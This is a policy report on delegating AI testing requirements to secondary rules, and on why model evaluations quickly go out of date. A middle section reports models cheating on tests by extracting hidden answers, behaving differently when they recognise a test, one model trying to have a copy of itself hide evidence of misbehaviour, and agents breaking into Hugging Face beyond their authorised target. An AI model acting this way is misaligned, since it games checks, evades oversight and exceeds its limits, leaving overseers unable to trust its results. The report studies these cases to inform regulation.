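# Delegating detailed technical requirements to secondary rules in AI safety regulation

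## General duties in the law, detail in rules below it

In two-tier regulation, the legislature passes an act that states general duties. A minister, a regulator or a standards body then writes the technical detail in separate documents, which it can change without a new act. Governments have long regulated drugs, cars and banks this way. Several now do the same for artificial intelligence, particularly for the duty of developers to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities.

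This design is unusually hard to apply to AI because a method for testing a model may stop being informative within months. If the rule that names the method cannot change as quickly, developers will be legally required to run a test that reveals little. The central question in drafting or judging such a law is whether a binding duty to test can keep up with changes in the tests.

### The four layers

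**Primary law** is an act passed by a legislature, and only the legislature can change it unless it delegates that power. For example, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, adopted the European Union's AI Act together. To change it, they had to pass another act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in July 2026 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). A firm that violates a primary law faces whatever penalty the act sets.

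The terms for these levels of law can mislead because they vary between jurisdictions. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a chapter on regulating the most advanced AI systems, points out that EU lawyers reserve the term "primary legislation" for the treaties between member states. The AI Act is officially a "Regulation", a word that in Britain and America usually means a rule one level below a statute.

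A **secondary rule** is a binding rule that a government or regulator makes under a power in a primary law. In the UK, a minister usually makes the rule, and the primary law sets who may use the power and by what procedure. The most common kind is the statutory instrument. Ministers and departments make about 3,500 of these a year, according to the UK Parliament's *What is Secondary Legislation?*, and Parliament has to consider only about 1,000 of them. It can approve or reject an instrument but cannot amend it. For example, when the government learns that a new substance is dangerous, it can add the substance to a list under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 without a new act of Parliament.

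In the EU, secondary rules are normally made by the Commission, the EU's executive, and take two forms. A delegated act supplements or amends non-essential parts of a primary law. An implementing act sets uniform conditions for applying the law and, as the Council of the European Union's *Implementing and delegated acts* explains, cannot modify it. The European Commission's *Implementing acts* describes the checks on both. The public normally has four weeks to comment on a draft of either kind. A committee of member states then usually votes on an implementing act. Parliament and the Council generally have two months to object to a delegated act, and can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

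Breaking a secondary rule is as unlawful for a firm as breaking the act, although the firm can also challenge the rule itself in court. UK courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, but they can quash a secondary rule, and the Institute for Government's *Secondary legislation* notes that they occasionally do.

**Guidance** is a published statement of how an authority reads the law. The authority can rewrite it, usually without a vote, so guidance tends to be the quickest layer to change and the weakest. A firm breaks no rule by ignoring guidance, but if the authority brings a case, the firm must persuade a court that its own reading of the law was better.

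A **technical standard** is a detailed specification that a standards body writes and only that body can revise. The EU's law on standardisation, *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), recognises three European bodies (CEN, Cenelec and ETSI) and lists consensus among their founding principles. Under its definition, a standard is something "with which compliance is not compulsory", so a firm can ignore one without consequence unless some law gives it legal effect. EU product law does this through a presumption of conformity, under which anyone who follows the named standard is taken to meet the legal duty unless the contrary is shown. A manufacturer may still choose another approach, but Pouget, in *Institutional Context*, a guide to the legal setting of the AI Act, observes that it must then usually show that its alternative is at least equivalent to the standard, and that many find the resulting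 uncertainty not worth the trouble.

The EU's "regulatory technical standards" in finance are binding secondary rules, though the name often leads people to think otherwise. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) correctly lists one of them, on how financial firms classify and report computer incidents, as hard law.

### General or specific, primary or secondary

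Whether a requirement sits in the act or in secondary rules is a separate choice from how specific it is, though people often treat the two as one. Acts are usually general and secondary rules specific, because a lower layer exists to fill in the one above. Schuett and colleagues place the wording of any requirement on a spectrum from principles ("drive at a reasonable speed") to rules (a limit of 70 miles per hour), and treat its legal level as a different matter.

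A statute can itself include details as specific as a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a law's duties apply. Article 51 of the AI Act, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in *CHAPTER V*, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps.

A secondary rule can be very vague. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, makes its rules under powers from an act of Parliament. Its rulebook requires firms to show, in Schuett and colleagues' summary, that fair treatment of customers is at the heart of their business. This requirement is binding, but it leaves almost everything to interpretation.

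Confusing the two distinctions leads to bad judgments of laws. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives a low mark to safety standards that are vague and "deferred to future development". That is fair if the detail never follows. But an act that deliberately defers the detail, sets a deadline for it and specifies who must write it could look much the same to an assessor who reads only the act.

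The figure of 10^25 is in primary law, but Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend it by delegated act when technology advances. The UK equivalent is Henry VIII powers, which let ministers amend an Act of Parliament by secondary rule. A drafter therefore has to decide separately how precise the wording is, which document contains it and who may change it.

### What a model evaluation is

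A model evaluation tests what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards work. Developers run these tests because, according to Schuett and colleagues, dangerous capabilities can emerge during training without anyone intending or predicting them. An evaluation of a model's ability to attack computer systems has four parts.

Testers start with the tasks. They might give the model a program with a hidden flaw and ask it to break in by finding and using the flaw.

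The next step is elicitation, in which testers try to draw out what the model can do. They can word the instructions well, give the model tools such as a command line, build software around it that lets it plan and retry (scaffolding), or train it further on similar problems (fine-tuning). Schuett and colleagues wrote in 2024 that good elicitation can raise measured ability significantly, that the best approach differs from model to model, and that the underlying science was "currently more art than science".

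Scoring turns the model's behaviour into a result. This can be simple for a break-in task, where the testers hide a secret string on the target machine and check whether the model retrieves it.

The last element is the threshold, the test result that triggers action, such as extra safeguards or a delayed release. It is based on what the model can do. Lawmakers use a different kind of threshold, based only on how much computation went into the model, as a first filter for deciding which developers must test.

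An evaluation's result depends heavily on elicitation, including how many attempts the model gets at a task. If a model solves a task one time in ten and its attempts are independent, it has a 10% chance of success with a single attempt. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A law that requires "an evaluation" without specifying the number of attempts therefore leaves open most of what determines the result.

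### One duty at three levels

A hypothetical act requires developers to "assess whether a model could give serious help to a cyberattack". A secondary rule and a test protocol, CY-1, sit below the act. The regulator later replaces CY-1 with CY-2.

| Level | Text | When CY-2 replaces CY-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty in the act | A developer must assess whether a model could give serious help to a cyberattack. | The text stays the same. |
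| Secondary rule | Before release, the developer must run the cyber protocol on the regulator's current list, report the result, and add safeguards if the model reaches the protocol's threshold. | The text stays the same, but it now points to a different test. |
| Named protocol | CY-1: 40 break-in tasks, a command line, one attempt at each task; threshold, 20 tasks solved. | CY-2: the same tasks, tools and threshold, with ten attempts at each task. |

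If the model from the calculation solves each task one time in ten, it will solve about 4 of the 40 tasks under the old protocol, CY-1, and about 26 under the new one, CY-2. Its developer owed nothing further under CY-1 but must add safeguards before release under CY-2. Changing a single number in a technical document has therefore made it unlawful to release the same model without added safeguards, and no legislator voted on the change. This is why it matters who may edit that document and who checks them.

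How fast this can happen depends on the wording of the middle layer. The invented rule points to a current list. If it had named CY-1 in its own text instead, the regulator would have had to amend the rule. If the rule were an EU delegated act, the ordinary feedback and objection periods would add about three months to the drafting time.

The legal effect of a pass also matters. Suppose CY-1 is outdated and the regulator has not yet replaced it. A developer can comply fully with the rule without knowing whether its model could help an attacker. If the act treats a pass as conclusive, the duty requires nothing beyond following the protocol. If a pass only raises a presumption of compliance, the regulator can still show that the developer failed in its duty.

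The AI Act imposes a general duty of this kind. Its Article 55, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but it does not set out the protocols. Until the EU publishes a harmonised standard (a European standard that the Commission has requested to support a law), providers may rely on a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet their duties. A provider that follows neither the code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission.

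### The argument for two tiers

The basic argument is that legislatures act too slowly to keep up with changes in AI test methods, but a vague duty is hard to enforce without detailed rules. So the act should set out the duty and leave the detail to secondary rules that can be changed quickly.

It is plausible that methods change quickly. Schuett and colleagues warned in 2024 that overly specific testing requirements might soon be obsolete, but this was a judgment about a young science, and they did not measure how long a test lasts. The section on what goes out of date in AI safety testing covers whether such measurements exist. The premise also may not hold for every requirement. Schuett and colleagues would make duties to report information to government quite specific, because it is fairly clear what governments need to ask for. A separate section covers which details belong at which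 level.

The argument for putting technical detail in secondary rules rests on an unstated premise that those rules can be updated quickly. Few would dispute that legislatures are slow. The Institute for Government gives lack of parliamentary time and capacity as one reason why acts leave out technical detail, and Schuett and colleagues say that updates at the legislative level usually take the longest. But this doesn't show that regulators are quick. Standards bodies that work by consensus can also be slow, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge, and whether a regulation can be updated faster than the documents beneath it varies by country. This report checks the premise against experience in the sections on finance, on official test methods for cars and chemicals, and on the AI laws of the EU, South Korea, China and the United States. The section on update procedures considers whether good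 drafting can make it true.

Breaches of vague duties are hard to prove. With a specific rule, a regulator checks whether the firm followed it. With a principle, the regulator must argue case by case that the firm's conduct fell short, which costs more and leaves firms less certain whether they comply. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that under process rules a regulator can verify that testing occurred "without exercising any qualitative judgment". That is an advantage, but a regulator who checks only that a test took place will not learn whether it was any good, and firms that face precise rules may tick boxes or game them. The section on staffing discusses whether regulators can hire people able to judge the quality of a test.

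Even if all the premises hold, Schuett and colleagues offer a serious alternative to the conclusion. For model evaluations, they would keep the wording abstract in the act, the regulations and the standards. They argue that developers know best how to elicit abilities from their own models, so developers should work out the detail while regulators and third parties watch closely and the government builds up expertise. The tier below the act would therefore contain very little for now, though they expect the rules to become more specific later.

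Their case rests on assumptions they state openly, including that regulators are better at judging what companies do than at writing detailed rules. They also assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, which counts against their case. If left to choose, a developer under the invented act could give its model one attempt at each task, see it solve 4 of 40, and claim to have met its duty. Someone outside the company must be able to say that one attempt is too few. Close oversight might be enough for that, but a binding minimum in a secondary rule would be much easier to enforce. Whether a legislature may delegate the power to set such a minimum is a constitutional question, and the answer varies by country.

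## What goes out of date in AI safety testing

The argument for two tiers assumes that test methods go out of date quickly. The organisations that build AI tests have now published enough corrections and retractions to show how quickly. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dropped the coding test SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, 18 months after publishing it. Less than five months later, it withdrew its recommendation of the replacement. A method's useful life is the time from when it is chosen until it no longer gives the information the law needs. The section on update procedures compares this with the time it takes to adopt a rule.

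Nearly all of this evidence concerns capability benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that developers use to compare models. Benchmarks are only a proxy for regulatory tests. No legislature is likely to require a test of advanced mathematics, and a test of whether a model can help build a weapon may go out of date faster or slower than a mathematics test. But both kinds of test need tasks, elicitation and scoring, and developers use some benchmarks in safety decisions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes tracking autonomous coding ability as an important part of the Preparedness Framework, the company's document on severe risks. The evidence also overrepresents tests that failed, because developers publish retractions only for tests that have stopped working.

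### Models outgrow the tasks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, so it can no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, saturated within 14 months. When it launched in July 2025, models had solved only three problems, and Clark (2025), in *Import AI 420*, relayed Epoch AI's comment that they had done so by making correct but unjustified assumptions. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gave the best single score as 6.3%. Epoch AI later measured 13% for GPT-5 Pro (*FrontierMath Tier 4*) and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro (*GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6%, solving 40 of the 41 private problems then in the set.

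These scores don't all come from the same test. Epoch AI gave models ten times more tokens (the units of text they read and write) in November 2025 because they kept running out, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In June 2026 it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Some of the rise therefore comes from a fairer test, but most of it can't. Even if all 19 of those problems had been unsolvable as first written, 31 sound ones remained, and the models of July 2025 solved three.

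Leaked answers are another possible explanation, since OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of its 48 original private problems. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems that Epoch AI had held back and only 25% of those that OpenAI could see.

Even the makers of a test find it hard to predict how long it will stay useful. HLF Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reports that when GPT-5.4 Pro held the record on FrontierMath, the benchmark's makers expected it to be saturated within a year or two. Tier 4, its hardest part, was saturated within months. A regulator that had used that forecast to schedule a review would probably have reviewed the test too late.

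Saturation is a particular problem for a safety duty. A low test score is some evidence that a model isn't dangerous. Once models pass nearly all of a test, the regulator loses that evidence but still has no proof of danger, because the tasks may be much easier than causing real harm.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, ran into a similar limit because its tasks were too short. It measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. In January 2026 it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but only five take 16 hours or more (METR, 2026). On 8 May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above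 16 hours are unreliable. The enlarged suite had covered the best models for just over three months, though it still works for weaker ones.

The reason lies in how METR calculates the horizon. It fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If a model fails few of the long tasks, they do little to fix h, and the rest of the curve decides it. METR (2026) showed how odd the results can be by altering the record of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. That better record lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to slope gently to allow for failures on easy tasks. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon to 7 hours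 11 minutes.

### Faulty and leaked tasks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check the change. Three engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in August 2024. In a February 2026 audit, OpenAI found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. In one, the hidden tests require a function name that is not in the description, so many correct solutions fail.

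That share is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so little room remained to measure progress.

Models had also been trained on some of the answers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the original fix word for word when given only a problem's identification number. This contamination makes the first fault worse, because a model that can reproduce the original fix can use the function name that the hidden tests require. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had been trained on.

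OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has 731 public tasks. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also adopted Pro for its public dashboard, and its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* lists grounding AI safety discussions as one purpose. The best pass rate on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited Pro as well. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. If a regulator had followed OpenAI's advice in February and written Pro into a rule, by July that rule would have relied on a discredited test.

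Some of Pro's tests rejected correct work, and others passed incomplete work. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing some broken ones. Some models also copied the answers from the projects' histories, and the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro for that reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The software vendor Hyrax (2026) reports that when Cursor, which makes coding tools, blocked access to those histories and restricted internet access, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Tests that reject correct work are the more dangerous fault for a safety regulator, because they make a model look less capable than it is.

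Tests written by experts can also contain such errors. Mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, but Epoch AI found errors in 42% of its problems across all tiers. An AI-assisted review had flagged many of them, and OpenAI used AI agents to audit Pro. Many of the faults had been there from the start, and better models made them easier to find. A protocol can therefore be defective when a regulator names it, without anyone knowing.

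The closest example to a regulatory test comes from cybersecurity. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% without its production safeguards. OpenAI worried that exposure to old flaws had affected the result, so it rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months. Astra then scored 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. The newer flaws may simply be harder to exploit, so the drop doesn't prove that exposure raised the first score. But Astra would have exceeded a 50% threshold on the original test and not on the rebuilt one.

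### One model, several scores

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended on how it counted cheating. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

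If a rule required extra safeguards above 40 hours, Sol's developer would have to add them under either of the other two scoring methods, but not under METR's standard one. It isn't obvious which method a regulator should prefer. A model that breaks into the grading system hasn't done the task, but it has shown a skill that a safety regulator would want to know about.

METR regarded none of the three as a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities. Seven months earlier, METR had relied more on a measured time horizon. It estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and cited this in judging the model a low-risk improvement.

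The software around a model can matter as much as the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and the ARC Prize foundation runs it with two harnesses, which are programs that connect a model to the test. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness alone, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on the reasoning-effort setting.

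News outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW did the same, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair comparison. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels. A regulator may also need both, because a common set-up allows a fair comparison between developers, but a test for danger should come closer to the best set-up a capable user could build.

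### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave differently because it recognises a test, much as some car makers programmed engines to detect emissions tests. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that models took fewer covert actions when they recognised they were being tested. This most directly affects tests of what a model tends to do, but a model could also hide an ability by failing on purpose.

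METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the test environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that this behaviour was easy to see. It would worry more if later models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

Good results are harder to interpret when a model may recognise that it is being tested. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that, without production safeguards, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Astra may well be better behaved, but a model that recognised the test would also score zero. METR argues that an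 evaluation before release cannot settle this kind of question, because evaluators need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Compute and benchmarks as proxies for danger

Compute thresholds, such as the AI Act's figure of 10^25 operations, rest on the assumption that more training computation means more capability. That link has weakened. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an older and generally weaker model. A single model's performance can also vary with no change in training compute, as Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 did. A compute threshold can still serve as a first filter if the legislature sets it low enough, but it is a poor way to rank the models above it.

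A benchmark score is itself a proxy for what a model can do outside the test. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work because they are self-contained and a program can score them. It found that models do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when evaluators judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Results also transfer poorly between fields. METR (2026) reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. On this evidence, benchmarks tend to overstate practical ability. But weak elicitation makes scores understate it, so a regulator can't correct them with a fixed discount.

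### What could replace the old tests

A regulator looking for an agreed method would find little to adopt. The *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) summarises a preprint that catalogued 231 benchmarks across 139 model releases from 11 developers in 2025. Of the benchmarks that the releases highlighted, 63.2% were used by only one developer. Developers also described the same test as measuring different abilities from one release to the next.

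Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that benchmarks made of short, text-only, easily graded tasks that experts can do are obsolete. It suggests giving up at least one of those features, for instance by setting problems that no human has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) does this with 68 open mathematical conjectures. It gives every model the same $300 budget per problem and requires each answer in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. Astra scored 3%, so scores can still rise a great deal. This design avoids many problems with leaked answers and faulty grading, but it suits mathematics far better than biological weapons, where nobody can safely check whether a model's solution works.

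Better tests also tend to take more time and money. One of METR's time-horizon evaluations already takes at least one to two weeks, and METR lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a result. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Burnham and Adamczewski, who work on benchmarks at Epoch AI, argue that saturation is less alarming than it seems and that AI can speed up the building of new tests. Faster test-building would help evaluators replace a bad test sooner, but a regulator would still have to change the rule that names it.

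### Which parts of a testing duty change most often

The table ranks the parts of a testing duty by how often evaluators had to change them between November 2025 and September 2026. The ranking is based on a handful of cases, so the order of neighbouring rows is rough. The threshold is the hardest part to rank because one stated in words, such as "serious help to a cyberattack", can outlast many tests, while a numerical one needs checking whenever the elicitation, tasks or scoring change.

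| Part of the duty | How often it changed | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation effort | With almost every new model | METR chooses suitable software for each model. Epoch AI raised its token budget tenfold in November 2025. ARC Prize reported results from a second harness in September 2026. |
| Tasks | Every few months | METR enlarged its suite in January 2026. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February and SWE-bench Pro by July. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of 50 Tier 4 problems in June. |
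| Scoring | At least twice | Epoch AI repaired a grader in January 2026. METR corrected its curve-fitting in March, which cut recent horizons by up to 20%. |
| Threshold | Once, in effect | After METR's notice of May 2026, nobody could reliably apply a threshold above 16 hours with its suite. |
| Risk domains | Once | OpenAI added a test for exceeding authorised targets after the Hugging Face attack. |
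| Purpose | Never | Evaluators changed how they measured dangerous ability, but still wanted to know whether a model had it. |

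## Deciding what the law fixes and what it delegates

For each part of a testing duty, a drafter must decide how precisely to word it and who should supply the detail. The answers differ from part to part. The purpose of testing has stayed the same even though evaluators change their elicitation methods with almost every new model.

### When detail is worth writing in advance

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules, whose content lawmakers settle before anyone acts, with "standards", whose content an adjudicator settles afterwards. Kaplow uses "standards" to mean general duties such as "drive at a reasonable speed", not technical standards. A rule usually costs more to create, but a general duty usually costs more to use because each firm has to work out what it requires, and then an adjudicator has to do the same.

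Writing the detail in advance therefore pays when many similar cases follow. If a rule costs R more to write than a general duty and saves c in each case, it is worth writing when

n × c > R

where n is the number of cases it governs. A speed limit governs millions of journeys. A rule that names an AI test governs only the models that developers release while the rule is in force and the test still works. If developers release m covered models a year, the test has a useful life of L years and the rule takes T years to adopt, then n = m × (L − T).

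Suppose developers release 40 covered models a year, and a detailed rule takes three months to adopt, costs $2 million more to write than general wording and saves $50,000 per release. If the rule's test lasts 18 months, as SWE-bench Verified did, it would govern 50 releases after adoption and save $2.5 million, slightly more than the added cost. If the test lasts five months, it would govern about seven releases and save about $330,000. General wording is therefore usually cheaper when there are few firms and change is fast.

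This sum leaves out the harm that a bad test fails to prevent. Kaplow's other main point is that firms are more likely to follow a rule whose requirements they can cheaply find out beforehand than a general duty whose content is decided only after they act. This matters a great deal here because a ruling that a developer tested its model badly is of little use if it comes two years after the model helped someone build a weapon.

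Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is set from how complex it is, so a drafter can set a rule in advance and still keep it very simple. For example, "at least ten attempts at each task" is easy to write and check, and it can stay in force when the tasks change.

### How specific, and who decides

In Schuett and colleagues' procedure for making this choice, the drafter first asks how specific a requirement should be at most, and then who should specify it.

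More specific wording makes sense when experts understand the risk and know which behaviour reduces it, or when firms badly need legal certainty, for instance to make long-term investments. If firms' incentives diverge from the public interest, the law should either prescribe behaviour or provide for close oversight.

Within that limit, the detail should go to a body that has the expertise and information, can update the text often enough, and has goals that match the law's. A regulator that cares only about avoiding accidents may neglect the effect on innovation, and a standards body dominated by industry may neglect harm to everyone else. Delegation is also safer when the higher body can oversee the lower one or take back the delegated power. For example, a regulator can keep the power to decide whether following a standard creates a presumption of conformity.

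The procedure does not weight these considerations, so two careful drafters could reach different answers. Schuett and colleagues themselves call it "a rather coarse tool".

For model evaluations, it points to general wording at every level. The most general version they describe would require "adequate methods" of testing. A slightly more specific one would name evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), specify which types of ability to test, involve independent third parties and require the results to inform decisions about release. They would not yet prescribe a detailed testing regime, because best practices do not exist.

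There was much more agreement that developers should test their models at all. In a survey of 51 experts in AI safety and governance cited in the chapter, 98% agreed that leading AI companies should evaluate their models for dangerous abilities. That is a good reason to put the duty to test in the act, even though the finding doesn't establish how to test.

Security controls protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because a thief who has them can bypass the developer's safeguards at a fraction of the cost of training. Good security depends on details of implementation, but AI security is a young field, and nobody knows how well some attacks specific to AI would work. National security agencies do have long experience of defending against hostile states, some of it classified. Schuett and colleagues therefore place security controls in the middle of the spectrum and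 think that regulators and standards bodies could write them with those agencies' help.

The close oversight they recommend could include requiring developers to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, before releasing the system. Some regulators might even work permanently in developers' offices.

If lawmakers start with principles and expect to add more specific rules later, the original act needs to include a power to make those rules, even if nobody uses it for years. Otherwise, moving from principles to rules will require a new act, causing the delay that two tiers are supposed to avoid.

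Regulators can also move from specific requirements to principles. American nuclear regulators did so from the 1990s, because their requirements had been burdensome and had still not prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island. Detailed early rules are even riskier for AI, because its regulators start out knowing less than the industry, whereas the nuclear regulators started out knowing more because the military had developed the technology.

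### Seven assumptions, two years on

Schuett and colleagues base their recommendation on seven assumptions, and accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if any of them is in doubt. Events in 2025 and 2026 are relevant to most of these assumptions.

They assume that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and that many safety practices are immature. Both assumptions still look right. OpenAI built its test for models that exceed their authorised targets only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it retracted two coding benchmarks within five months. The outline of a safety framework is more settled than the tests. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that developers' frameworks have served as a foundation for the EU AI Act and for state laws in California and New York.

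The assumption that developers are best placed to invent safety practices looks weaker. METR, Epoch AI and ARC Prize, none of which builds leading models, created many of the tests on which developers now report results. Schuett and colleagues credit METR with first developing the kind of safety framework that the big companies adopted. The assumption is stronger for eliciting a model's capabilities, because an outsider without deep access to the model may never find out what it can do.

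Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop a pledge to pause, partly because of competition, supports this. OpenAI's audits are some evidence against it, since the company publicly discredited tests on which leading models scored about 80%, but a developer gives up much less by withdrawing a benchmark than by delaying a model. Schuett and colleagues are also unsure what follows from poor incentives, because firms that cannot be trusted with principles may also game rules.

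They also assume that regulators lack expertise and access to information, which the section on staffing examines. The recommendation depends most on a related assumption, that regulators can judge a developer's practices better than they can write detailed rules. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol partly supports this assumption, because METR could still judge the model's risk from other evidence when the time horizon was too uncertain for a numerical rule. But METR is one of the most experienced evaluators in the world, and some of that evidence came from OpenAI, so a new regulator might do much worse.

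Finally, they assume that developers, being few and rich, can cope with legal uncertainty. This is plausible for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which they name, but less so for a smaller company whose model only just crosses a compute threshold.

On balance, these events strengthen the case for keeping test protocols out of binding rules, but they make it harder to justify letting developers decide how thoroughly to test.

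### Who can write the detail

The table compares six possible writers of detailed requirements. Schuett and colleagues discuss legislatures, regulators and standards bodies in this role, but they give outside evaluators only the job of checking developers. The row on private verifiers is therefore an inference, and all the ratings are rough.

| Writer | Speed | Expertise in AI testing | Independence from developers | Legal force |
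|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Usually slowest | Low | High, though firms lobby it | Binding |
| Minister | Months | Depends on officials | High, but subject to politics | Binding, though a court can quash the rule |
| Regulator | Months for a rule, less for guidance | Limited, but can grow | Fairly high, with a risk of capture | Rules bind if the act gives the power; guidance does not |
| Standards body | Often slow, because it needs consensus | High, but much of it comes from industry | Low if industry dominates | None, unless a law gives it some |
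| Licensed private verifier | Possibly weeks | Possibly high | Doubtful if developers choose and pay it | None, unless a law gives it some |
| Developer | Weeks | Highest for its own models | None | None, unless a law requires the firm to follow its own text |

Among those who could write the detailed requirements, the people who know most about a model tend to be the least independent of its developer. One way to address this is to let the experts draft the requirements and give someone more independent the power to reject them.

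Some American bills would license private verifiers, which looks like a compromise. But if developers can choose their verifier, verifiers may compete for business by requiring less of developers. A government that licenses verifiers must therefore be able to tell strict verifiers from lenient ones, which takes much of the expertise it hoped to get from them.

### What a developer writes, it can loosen

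A developer's safety framework can serve as the lower tier of a two-tier system. According to Schuett and colleagues, it typically describes which abilities would call for more safeguards and what those safeguards are, and it commits the developer to test for those abilities and to pause if the safeguards cannot be put in place.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. It called these AI Safety Levels, after the American biosafety levels for laboratories. If Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, it would pause training. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

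Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that more flexible responses replaced the fixed trigger. One executive explained the change by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also added sections on a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review of those reports, and Anthropic (2026) presented the changes as a way to increase transparency and accountability. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close observers still thought that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that developers' safety commitments are worthless.

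That conclusion goes too far, because developers can revise their frameworks faster than any public body is likely to. Anthropic lists version 3.1 on 2 April, 3.2 on 29 April and 3.3 on 26 May, making four versions in 13 weeks. The ordinary feedback and objection periods for a single EU delegated act take about as long. Schuett and colleagues argue that legislatures, regulators and standards bodies currently lack the knowledge to write these policies in detail, and that regulators should concentrate on overseeing what companies write.

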